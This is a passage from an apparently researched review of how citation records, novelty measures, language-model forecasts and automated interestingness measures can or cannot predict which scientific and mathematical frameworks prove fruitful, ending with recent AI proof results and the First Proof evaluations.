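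In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies citations at Leiden University, gave the name "sleeping beauty" to a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. To find such papers, he set thresholds for the lengths of the sleep and the waking period and for the citation rate in each.

In a later search, van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, looked at the 1,035,533 physics papers from 1980 to 1994 that averaged at most one citation a year over their first ten years. Only 389 of them, or about one in 2,700, received at least five citations a year over the next ten. More than half of these concerned applications.

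Other counts suggest that late recognition is rare. Ye and Bornmann (2016), in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*, found 126 typical sleeping beauties among 166,870 natural science articles from 1980, and 5,718 articles with the opposite history, an early peak followed by a decline.

The figures depend heavily on the thresholds. If van Raan had required ten citations a year after the sleep, his 389 papers would have shrunk to 41, and if he had required twenty, to seven. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, therefore proposed a score that needs no thresholds, the beauty coefficient. Let cₜ be the number of citations a paper receives in year t after publication, and let its best year be year m. Draw a straight line from the citations in year 0 to those in year m. The height of the line in year t is

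ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m,

and the beauty coefficient is

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = m.

Suppose a paper receives no citations for twenty years and then 40 in year twenty. The line rises by two a year, so the gaps between the line and the paper's record are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 38 in year nineteen. The denominator is 1 in each year without citations, so B is the sum of the gaps, 380. A paper whose yearly citations grow steadily from 0 to 40 lies on the line and scores 0. If the first paper had instead received four citations in each of years 1 to 19, it would score only 76, because each of those years' gaps would be smaller by 4 and divided by 4.

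The score also grows with the number of citations in the peak year. Twenty years without citations followed by a year with 400 would give 3,800. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it risky to compare papers from different fields or periods, since citation rates are much higher in some fields than in others.

They calculated B for 22,379,244 papers from the Web of Science, a database covering most fields, and for 384,649 physics papers. The scores form a continuum, with no natural line between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Ke and colleagues conclude that late recognition is "not exceptional", but a continuum doesn't make high scores common. The thousandth-highest score is about 318, so the invented paper with 40 citations in year twenty would rank among the top thousand out of 22 million.

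Van Raan's figure of one in 2,700 is more useful to an evaluator. Most neglected papers stay neglected, so a defender of an ignored framework needs better evidence than the fact that other ignored work was later recognized.

### Where the sleepers are and who wakes them

Branches of physics, chemistry and mathematics supply some of the largest shares of the top 0.1 per cent of scores. Ke and colleagues say that these disciplines produce sleeping beauties at higher rates than others. However, they publish each field's share of the top papers, and a large field would have a large share even if its rate were ordinary. Statistics also ranks high. By their measure, citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, the origin of principal component analysis, took off in 2002.

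Late recognition often comes from readers in another field. About 80 per cent of the thousand highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field. In 1977, for example, the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of how a small social group split in two. Hardly anyone cited it for almost thirty years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used its data to test a method for finding communities in networks, and the study became a standard example in network science.

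This is a serious difficulty for early judgement. An expert in a paper's field may be right that it has little to offer there, but can hardly be expected to know what a field that doesn't yet exist will need. The link between Pearl's message passing and turbo codes also came from outside his field, though his work had already succeeded there.

### Forecasts from the first five years

Ke and colleagues wrote that existing models of citation could not predict delayed recognition. In all of those models, a paper either starts to collect citations early or never collects many. When they randomly reassigned citations among the physics papers, keeping the order of publication, the highest score was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data.

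The best-known forecasting model is that of Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*. It makes three assumptions:

- Papers with many citations attract more.
- Every paper's novelty fades.
- Papers differ in "fitness", which stands for how the research community responds to them.

From these Wang and colleagues derived a formula for a paper's total citations t years after publication:

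c(t) = 30 × [exp(λ Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1].

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below x. The fitness λ alone determines a paper's eventual number of citations, 30(e^λ − 1). A paper takes roughly e^μ years to collect most of its citations, and σ measures how slowly they tail off. A forecaster fits λ, μ and σ to the early record, then calculates later totals from the formula.

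Two invented papers show why this is hard. Both have σ = 1. Paper A has λ = 1 and μ = 1.61, and paper B has λ = 2 and μ = 2.28.

| Total citations after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 30 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 2 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 49 | 52 |
| Paper B | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 19 | 140 | 192 |

The citation totals of papers A and B never differ by more than three in the first five years, a gap that chance could easily produce. But after thirty years paper B has almost three times as many citations as paper A.

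Wang and colleagues allowed for this by forecasting a range for each paper. They fitted the model to the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s, and thirty years after publication 93.5 per cent of the papers had citation counts within their ranges, though a wide range is easier to hit than a narrow one. They also noted that early and late citations stop correlating for the papers that eventually receive the most citations. Their model cannot account for cases such as Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks, whose citations rose sharply four decades after publication.

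A second team got much worse results with the model. Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, report that it gave unreasonable parameter values and enormous errors for 14.75 per cent of papers. Overall, it predicted long-term citations less accurately than simply using short-term citations as the estimate. *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), by the model's creators, attributes the errors to overfitting, which means fitting the noise in a short record as if it were a pattern. It reports that standard methods that discourage extreme parameter values avoid this, and that the model then beats the simple estimate. The reply is plausible, since papers A and B show how little the early record restricts λ. But it also means that the forecast for such papers depends largely on what the forecaster assumes beforehand.

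Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, extended the test to fifty years. They grouped 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968 by the shape of their citation histories. For the 71.5 per cent of papers whose citations came earliest, the model forecast well from ten years of data. It failed for the 374 papers, 8 per cent of the sample, whose citations came latest. Citation growth for these papers picked up again about twenty years after publication, which no model fitted to the first ten years predicted.

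About 60 per cent of these 374 papers, or some 224, were among the most cited tenth of the sample after fifty years. That tenth contains 467 papers, so nearly half of it came from the group on which the model performed worst. Two years after publication, the 374 papers had about as many citations as the rest.

Reia and Fontanari conclude that citation counts are essentially worthless for evaluating work early. This goes a little too far, because ten years after publication the late group already had the highest median count. A fairer conclusion is that early citations identify ordinary papers well but exceptional ones badly. Forecasting is also easier in this sample than in practice, because it includes only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, about a fifth of what the journals published, and so leaves out true sleeping beauties.

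### Unusual combinations of sources

Other researchers look for signs in the paper itself that an evaluator can see on the day of publication. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied the reference lists of 17.9 million papers.

1. They took every pair of references in a paper and noted which two journals the pair came from.
2. They shuffled the citations of the whole database at random, keeping each paper's number of citations and their spread over time, to see how often each pair of journals would occur by chance.
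3. They gave each pair a score, positive if it occurred more often than chance would produce and negative if it occurred less often.
4. They called a paper conventional if its median score was in the upper half of all papers, and novel if at least about a tenth of its pairs had negative scores.

They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5 per cent by citations eight years after publication.

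| Hits per 100 papers | Novel | Not novel |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Not conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Hits were most common among papers that cited a mostly familiar set of sources with a few unusual pairings. Uzzi and colleagues called the pattern nearly universal across 243 fields. In the odds formula for early indicators, this combination multiplies the odds of a hit by about 1.9, but 91 of every 100 papers with it were not hits.

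A 2014 study by Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans found the same overall trend, but the combination that was best overall ranked first in only 64.4 per cent of the 243 fields. Three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4 per cent of all the unusual pairings, so the measure partly reflects which journals authors cite.

Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), who report that study in *Co-citations in context*, also question the random shuffle. It can replace a reference in quantum physics with one in entomology, which a physicist would be unlikely to cite. One set of applied physics papers contained a single reference to genetics, and a shuffle across all of science raised the number to 1,496. Against such a baseline, ordinary pairings within a field look far more conventional than they are. When Bradley and colleagues shuffled references only within a field, the general pattern disappeared.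 Conventional papers were more likely to be hits only in immunology and metabolism, and novel papers only in applied physics. The results also changed with the definition of a hit. Three fields are a small sample, but enough to refute a claim that the pattern is universal.

In a 2017 study, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They found that such papers receive fewer citations than others over the first few years but more over a longer period. If that is right, an assessment based on five years of citations is biased against novel work, which is the work evaluators most need to find.

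However, this finding depends on how well the measure captures novelty. In *New and atypical combinations*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues tested both kinds of novelty measure on 230,854 physics articles, using papers connected with Nobel prizes and other milestones as one check. They found that a measure based on first appearances has difficulty telling novel papers from others, and that the measure based on unusual combinations overlaps with measures of how interdisciplinary a paper is. A paper that introduces a new framework but cites only its own field's classics, as a mathematical paper may, would look unoriginal on either measure.

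### Forecasts by language models

Language models can read a paper's title and abstract, so a forecaster no longer has to wait for citations or rely on the reference list. *MIRAI* (2026) reviews earlier systems that work this way. One converted titles and abstracts into lists of numbers and used them to predict whether each paper would finish above or below a chosen citation rank. It was right 80 per cent of the time without using information about the authors or the journal. A system by Hirako and colleagues reached a rank correlation of 0.436 on papers in computational linguistics, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no better than chance.

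A forecaster trained for one field can do better. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.826 for ForeCite, a 2025 system tested on biomedical papers. *LLM4Impact* (October 2026) forecasts citations for each of the first five years. On one of its test sets, the typical error in the logarithm of the count grew from 0.68 in the first year to 0.92 in the fifth. If these are natural logarithms, the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about two in the first year and two and a half in the fifth. The model uses the paper's text along with information about its authors, institution, journal and place in the citation network, so some of its accuracy may come from the authors' reputation.

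An accuracy of 80 per cent is also less useful than it sounds when success is rare. If a forecaster correctly classifies 80 per cent of fruitful frameworks and 80 per cent of the others, a favourable forecast multiplies the odds that a framework is fruitful by four. If one framework in a hundred is fruitful, only about 4 per cent of those with favourable forecasts will be.

Leakage is a more basic worry. A language model's training text from 2025 may include hundreds of papers that cite an article from 2020, so its forecast for that article could be partly a memory. *LLM-Metrics* measures how strongly a model remembers each paper and finds a correlation of only 0.15 with the paper's citations. This suggests that memory alone gives a weak forecast, but other systems use different models and papers, so leakage may still affect them.

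*PreScience* (2026) checks for leakage more directly by comparing each model's scores on papers from the month before and the month after its training data ended. If the models were relying on memory, their scores should fall sharply after the cutoff. GPT-5.2 stayed in first place, though its score fell slightly, from 5.71 to 5.60. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 5.05 to 5.01, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 4.90 to 5.06. However, the task was to work out what a paper would contribute, not how many citations it would get.

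A five-year citation forecast is much harder to test cleanly, because the papers must appear after the model's training data ends and then five years must pass. For the models that *PreScience* tested, whose training data ended in 2025, a clean test will not be possible until 2030. Running one now requires a model whose training data ended at least five years ago.

Language models may also change what citations measure. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models real papers on one topic, hid details such as the authors' names, and let each model cite only a few. Models from different companies preferred the same papers, and a program could predict their choices from the titles and abstracts. Experts who saw the same papers showed no such shared preference. Combining several models removed less than half of the excess concentration of citations on the favored papers. The experiment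 covered only one topic and didn't test whether the models' choices reach published papers. But if researchers accept such suggestions, a program that forecasts citations from abstracts could become more accurate just because it favors the same papers as the models that choose the references.

### What citations miss about frameworks

Even a perfect forecast of citations would not predict a framework's fruitfulness, because citations are counted for single papers, while a framework is usually spread over several papers and books, as Nash's was. None of the large studies separates frameworks from experiments, surveys or single theorems, so their averages may not hold for frameworks.

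Researchers also stop citing what everyone in their field knows. Johan Jensen's 1906 paper on convex functions is one of the ten highest-scoring sleeping beauties in mathematics, with an awakening in 2006. But mathematicians had used Jensen's inequality as a standard tool for most of the intervening century. The late burst of citations shows a change in who cited the paper. Citation counts can also overstate a framework's success, because a citation in a hostile review counts as much as one in a successful application. The attacks on catastrophe theory in 1977 and 1978 would have raised its count.

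The results also depend on which journals a database covers. Reia and Fontanari used the records of the American Physical Society, as did the 1960s test of the 2013 model, and these include only citations from the society's own journals. A. L. Patterson's 1939 paper on measuring particle size with X-rays has the third-highest beauty coefficient in all of science, but it isn't among the leaders in those records because most of its citations came from other journals.

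Research may be used in practice but rarely cited in journals. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, matched 919,222 biomedical papers with the American patents that cite them. The rank correlation between citations from patents and citations from papers was only 0.228, and the two lists of most cited papers had little overlap. More than 6,000 of the papers were cited by patents but not by other papers. For most papers, patent citations lagged behind paper citations by a median of six years, so a five-year assessment would miss much of this use.

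## Programs that score how interesting a mathematical result is

Citation records show how other people responded to a result, so they can't help on the day it appears. A program that invents its own mathematics needs to judge results sooner. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, illustrate how quickly true but worthless statements pile up. If a program starts with ten provable statements, joins every pair with "and", and repeats this with the new statements, their number grows from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, ignoring small factors. The program therefore needs an interestingness measure, a computable score that determines which concepts or theorems it keeps and develops. If such a measure worked on new mathematics, evaluators could also use it as an early indicator of fruitfulness.

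### Hand-written measures

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote the Automated Mathematician, or AM, which explored elementary set theory and number theory using 243 hand-coded heuristics. According to Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), some of these rated a concept, for instance by how many examples it had or by its links to other highly rated concepts. AM used the ratings to choose what to explore next, and so arrived at the concept of prime numbers.

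In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned how much AM had really discovered. They argued that Lenat's published account did not always match the program, and that some heuristics seemed written to produce one particular discovery. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied the same year in *Why AM and EURISKO appear to work* (EURISKO was a later program that could also change its own heuristics). They traced much of AM's success to LISP, the programming language it used. AM stored each concept as a short LISP program, and LISP's basic operations are so close to those of set theory that a small change to one program often produced another meaningful concept. AM's measure of interestingness may therefore have looked good because most of the concepts it had to choose from were already interesting.

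Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh built the best-known successor, HR, around 2000. It makes new concepts from old ones with a small set of rules and scores them with fixed formulas. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues re-implemented five of these formulas.

- Applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept. Among the first hundred positive integers, 25 are prime, so primality scores 0.25.
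- Comprehensibility is one divided by the number of construction steps. Multiplication gives divisibility, divisibility gives the number of divisors, and requiring exactly two divisors gives the primes. That takes three steps, so the score is 1/3.
- Parsimony favours concepts that involve fewer numbers. "Is prime" concerns one number and "divides" concerns two.
- Novelty compares the concept's examples with those of other concepts.
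- Productivity is the share of all items in the theory whose construction used the concept.

Productivity is the measure closest to fruitfulness, but every new concept scores zero on it. A new concept gets a score on the other four measures immediately, but none of those scores depends on what anyone could do with the concept.

### Value as compression

Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, propose a single principle to replace such lists. A body of theorems is valuable if it is short to write down and many other statements can be proved from it in a few steps. A new theorem is useful to the extent that adding it improves this balance. The principle gives sensible results in simple cases. Joining a hundred theorems into one gains nothing, because the combined theorem is as long as the hundred separate ones. Adding an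 ugly variant of a known theorem also gains nothing, unless the variant is shorter or helps prove more.

They also expect useful theorems to be surprising. Suppose a learner estimates how likely a statement is to be true. If it gives a statement a probability of 5 per cent and someone then proves it, the surprise is −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. The learner can also calculate the expected surprise before anyone has a proof. This is 1 bit for a statement it considers equally likely to be true or false, and 0.08 bit for one it considers 99 per cent likely to be true. A program could use the expected surprise to decide where to look, although many uncertain statements are of no interest to anyone.

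Bengio and Whitammer offer the principle as a hypothesis and report no experiment. They leave practical applications of theorems for later work, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute the objective directly, because it refers to every provable statement. As a substitute, they suggest looking at how a theorem is used and how often. Gangloff turns this into a formula. If n proofs use a theorem, stating it once saves

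(n − 1) × length of its proof − length of its statement,

with n − 1 replaced by zero if nobody uses it. A theorem with a proof of 200 symbols and a statement of 20 saves 780 symbols when five proofs use it. On the day someone proves it, no other proof uses it and its score is −20. This version of compression therefore has nothing to offer an early evaluator.

There is better evidence that accepted mathematics as a whole is compressible. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) studied Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. They measured the length of each item as written, and again after replacing every name by its definition until only basic symbols remained. The typical written length stayed between about 50 and 120 words and symbols, however many layers of definitions an item was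 built on. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest expansion was about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

Decimal notation works in the same way. Counting in ones takes a million marks to write a million, but with names for the powers of ten, any number below a million can be written as a sum of at most 54 terms. Aksenov and colleagues proved that arbitrary strings, in which order matters, can't be shortened this much. There are so many possible strings that a set of abbreviations growing only polynomially with length can extend one's reach by at most a constant factor. They infer that human mathematics is a small, compressible part of everything provable, and propose keeping programs inside that part.

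Compression is a reasonable way to exclude rubbish, but it doesn't rank what remains. One example from Aksenov and colleagues is the statement in Mathlib that zero is an infinitesimal number. The statement is trivial, but it expands from eight words and symbols to 3.6 × 10³¹ because the definitions behind it are deep. A barren theory with many layers of definitions would probably compress just as well. Aksenov and colleagues also suggest scoring an item by its role in supporting other valuable items, but that again requires later use.

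Another measure compares the length of a theorem's proof with the length of its statement. Gangloff reports that Patel and colleagues used it in 2026 and checked it against how much a theorem compresses a library. The measure has obvious exceptions, since a routine calculation can need a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

### Learning a measure by rediscovery

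Tsoukalas and colleagues had a program search for a formula instead of choosing one themselves. They first built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a theory step by step.

- The state is the theory so far, meaning all its definitions, conjectures and theorems and a record of which came from which.
- The actions are nine rules for making definitions, four for making conjectures, and attempts to prove or disprove a conjecture automatically. One rule, for example, turns "x times z equals y" into "some z exists such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y.
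- The reward is 1 whenever the program produces an item on a fixed list and 0 otherwise. For number theory the list has 180 items from an introductory textbook, ranging from simple properties of relations to Goldbach's conjecture. A second list has 67 items about arithmetic in a finite system of 27 elements.

An interestingness measure here is a short program that scores any item, given the current theory. FERMAT uses the scores to choose what to develop. The search method is called EvoAbstract.

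1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives some of the best measures so far and writes new ones.
2. Each new measure guides 16 runs of FERMAT, and its score is the average reward.
3. The process repeats for 64 rounds, with four separate populations of measures to preserve variety.
4. Every eight rounds, the language model picks out reusable pieces of the best measures and adds them to a library for later rounds.

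The table gives the average number of listed items that FERMAT produced in a 60-second run.

| Measure | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Best of 64 measures written by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
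| Evolution without step 4 | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolution clearly helped, but step 4, the main innovation, did not clearly help. EvoAbstract beat the simpler version from only one starting point, by 1.57 items, and the standard deviation across its four runs there was 10.5. From the barest starting point, the best evolved measure improved on random choice, but preferring concepts with few construction steps achieved almost two thirds of that improvement. The novelty baseline did no better than chance, but that may not count against novelty, because the formula that Tsoukalas and colleagues print gives the highest score to a concept whose examples match those of many others.

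Rediscovery is a weak test for new frameworks because anything off the list earns zero reward, whether it is a worthless definition or an original one that would have opened a new field. The search also rewarded measures for finding the same items that the table counts, so the scores do not show whether the measures would work in another branch of mathematics. GPT-4o-mini's training text presumably included a good deal of elementary number theory. As with AM, there is also a question of how much of the success came from the program, since Tsoukalas and colleagues supplied the rules, the starting concepts and the list of right answers.

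The best average was only 13 per cent of the number theory list. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their measures rated equality too highly, which filled the theories with empty statements. They also describe primality as a bottleneck, since much of the list depends on it. When a run did reach the primes, its theory was already so large that useful steps involving them were hard to find.

### Predicting what mathematicians single out

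Gangloff bases the standard of value on choices mathematicians have already made. The main data are 237,115 hand-written theorems in Mathlib, with three labels.

- Marked theorems are those that contributors list among the main results at the top of a file. There are 3,205.
- Listed theorems appear on one of four lists that Mathlib's community maintains, including a well-known list of 100 theorems for comparing proof-checking systems and an undergraduate curriculum.
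- Named theorems are those whose documentation uses a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. There are 1,684.

The labels overlap little. The two that overlap most are "listed" and "named", and only 10 per cent of theorems with either label have both.

Gangloff tests whether these choices can be predicted from 15 ex-ante features, properties that a program can compute as soon as a theorem has a statement and a proof, before anyone uses it. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its assumptions, how improbable its wording is according to a language model, and how much it differs from earlier results. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement and the longest chain of earlier results beneath it. One feature is the Shannon entropy of the branches of mathematics that the theorem draws on. A theorem that uses four results from algebra scores 0 bits, and one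 that uses a single result from each of four branches scores 2 bits.

For each label, a statistical model learns one weight per feature and adds up the weighted features to score a theorem. Gangloff tests the model on files it was not trained on and reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen theorem with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen theorem without the label from the same branch. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gangloff compares the model with a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-32B from 2024, which rates each theorem's importance from 0 to 9 with the theorem's name hidden.

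| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use by other theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All ex-ante features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Ex-ante features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

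No single feature did as well as the whole set, which counts against systems that rely on one formula. These figures are respectable, but as with citation forecasts, they are less useful than they sound because the target is rare. Contributors marked only 1.4 per cent of the theorems. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, and a cut-off lets through a tenth of the unmarked theorems, only about 6 in every 100 theorems above the cut-off would be marked ones.

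The comparison in the table favours the features, since the judge saw only the statement. When Gangloff also showed it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it matched the features on marked and named theorems and beat them on listed ones by 0.045. Gangloff attributes this lead to the canon, meaning the results that people teach, survey and treat as landmarks. Gangloff doubts that it comes from remembering famous statements, because the lead was about the same on the undergraduate curriculum as on the lists of famous theorems. Whichever explanation is right, this advantage would be of little use for a new framework, which is not yet in the canon.

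Gangloff then added features for how much later theorems use each result, which changed the AUROC by 0.000, +0.003 and −0.001. Later use therefore added almost nothing to the ex-ante features in predicting which theorems mathematicians single out. The test doesn't show whether ex-ante features can forecast later use, because use was an input and not what the model had to predict. Use alone predicted the labels poorly, which suggests that being singled out and being used are largely different things. Fruitfulness is closer to being used. Gangloff cites a 2026 network analysis of Mathlib by Li and colleagues that also links use more to technical convenience than to depth.

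The labels have limits as well. Mathlib covers mostly undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics, which others had sorted and polished long before anyone wrote it in Lean. Contributors seldom formalise theories that led nowhere, so Mathlib also lacks failures. A main result is often the theorem that a file's lemmas lead up to, so its long chain of earlier results may partly reflect how people organise files. The labels also come without reasons. In a 2026 survey that Gangloff cites, Pedro Quaresma and Pierluigi Graziani asked experts what makes a theorem in geometry interesting. The answers fell under six headings: simplicity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, beauty, and historical or teaching value. A theorem's statement and proof contain little information about its usefulness or history.

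### Other communities and later choices

One set of weights predicted all three labels almost as well as separate sets did, keeping 91 per cent of their above-chance accuracy for marked theorems, 99 per cent for listed ones and 98 per cent for named ones. The shared weights raise a theorem's score if its proof is long for its statement and rests on a deep chain of results from several branches, and if the theorem differs from earlier ones. They lower the score if a general language model assigns the theorem's wording a low probability.

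Separate weights for each branch of mathematics did slightly worse than common weights. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians' tastes don't differ between branches in ways these features can express, although weights for a single branch are also fitted to less data. Individual authors do seem to have stable tastes. Gangloff split the papers of each of 500 prolific authors into two halves and estimated the author's preferences separately from each half. The deviations from the common weights had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27 between the halves, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the author's field.

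Shared weights learned on Mathlib also worked on some labels in two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, which have different communities and rules of logic. In Metamath they picked out theorems on the list of 100 with an AUROC of 0.769, against 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath. In HOL Light they picked out theorems named after a person with an AUROC of 0.749, against 0.715 for weights fitted to HOL Light. They did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.416, on Metamath results with other names, which are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law.

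New frameworks usually appear in ordinary papers, where the features are much weaker predictors. Gangloff tried to predict which results authors had stated in the introductions of 20,144 preprints from 2010 to 2018. Features of the statement scored 0.529, barely above chance, while features of the proof scored 0.626 and the judge scored 0.669. Informal proofs leave most of their dependencies unstated, so a program cannot compute some of the most informative features.

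In one test, Gangloff also took the four lists as they stood at four dates from January 2024 to July 2025 and had the models predict which unlisted theorems curators would add later. The features reached 0.80 to 0.85 and the judge 0.85 to 0.89. But the added theorems were mostly old ones, such as Roth's theorem from 1953, so the test shows how well the models predict curators' additions and is little evidence that they can predict the future of mathematics.

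A harder test was to predict which of a paper's numbered results later authors would cite, using 4,244 preprints where they had cited some and not others. The features scored 0.569, the judge 0.591 and the two together 0.601. The opinion of the paper's own authors was a better guide: whether they put a result in the introduction and which label they gave it (theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma) together scored 0.625. Adding the features and the judge raised that by 0.025. Of the tests on theorems, this one comes closest to forecasting use.

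The language models' memory of the papers does not seem to explain these results. On 1,418 papers posted after the models' release, the judge scored 0.702, compared with 0.674 on the older papers, and the features scored 0.590, compared with 0.526. Gangloff attributes the improvement to the older files being incomplete. Testing on newer papers avoids much of the leakage that affects citation forecasts by language models, because authors choose what to put in an introduction when they write it, so the outcome is known without a five-year wait.

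### Choosing between variants and judging definitions

People who build frameworks often choose between close variants of an idea, as Selten did when he refined Nash's equilibrium. To test this kind of choice, Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 theorems that had been singled out, such as special cases and weaker statements, and kept those that an automatic prover could prove. A new set of weights ranked the real theorem above its variants in 62 per cent of groups once trivial variants were removed, compared with 45 per cent for the judge and 26 per cent for chance.

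However, most of this success came from one type of feature, how predictable the statement was from the text before it in the file. The file's author had written that text to lead up to the real theorem, so it revealed which statement was real. Without such features, the model ranked the real theorem first in only 33 per cent of groups, against 21 per cent for chance with trivial variants included. Even that small advantage did not carry over to kinds of variant that the model had not been trained on. When Gangloff left special cases out of the training data, the model ranked the special case above the real theorem 84 per cent of the time.

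The results for definitions matter most for frameworks, since a framework begins with definitions. Mathlib's contributors list 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. Unlike with theorems, later use was the best predictor of which ones they listed, with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.609 for ex-ante features and 0.549 for the judge. The weights that worked for theorems were barely better than chance for definitions, at 0.522.

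Gangloff tested whether the features could forecast use. The task was to predict which of the 7,577 definitions that existed on 1 July 2024 would be in the most used tenth in the 2026 version of Mathlib. Once the model had each definition's use in 2024, the ex-ante features added nothing (−0.002). They added at most 0.013 to a prediction of which definitions' use would grow most. The most direct evidence so far on whether a definition's form shows what it will be good for is therefore negative, though it covers only about two years in one library, and better features might do better.

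Gangloff suggests that a program try out each new definition and see what theorems it leads to before deciding whether to keep it. Barkeshli and colleagues similarly want software for mathematical discovery to produce a research programme as well as proofs, and want independent criteria, including human evaluation, to check its choice of discoveries. A program could complete such a trial much faster than a community of mathematicians. But if it counted only its own uses of the definition, as HR's productivity score does, it could give a high rating to a concept that is useful only for proving more theorems that nobody wants.

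## How frameworks proposed by AI systems are and could be assessed

Gangloff suggested that a program try out each new definition before deciding whether to keep it. AI systems are now good enough at proving theorems to run such trials, and some may soon propose frameworks of their own. But nearly all their proofs so far answer existing questions using existing definitions.

### Proofs of questions that people asked

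*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists the year's main results. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps. On 20 November he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, and released it as a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines. Experts were still checking some of the results in November.

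The disproof of Erdős's conjecture applied existing tools to a problem where nobody had used them, so it required no new framework. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers the problem of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify to be unresolved, as it was in the days of Lenat's AM.

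The most careful tests of AI systems on research mathematics come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems that they have solved but not published. Its first paper, *First Proof* (2026), counts new definitions and frameworks as part of research but tests only the stage of finding proofs. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four systems on ten problems and had thirty experts referee the solutions. Between them, the systems solved seven problems. They did best where a problem resembled published work. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting its author's published proof of a similar problem, and several solutions borrowed his wording without citing him. On another problem, one system impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human solution.

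*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the third batch, released in October, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, solved seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches into one success rate because the problems and the scoring had changed. The third batch again tested only proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues hold that finding the right definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving conjectures, but they wrote in June that they "do not have concrete proposals" for experiments to measure whether AI systems can do it.

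### What experts found in the October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published the largest body of AI mathematics so far, 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them from about 4,000 problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

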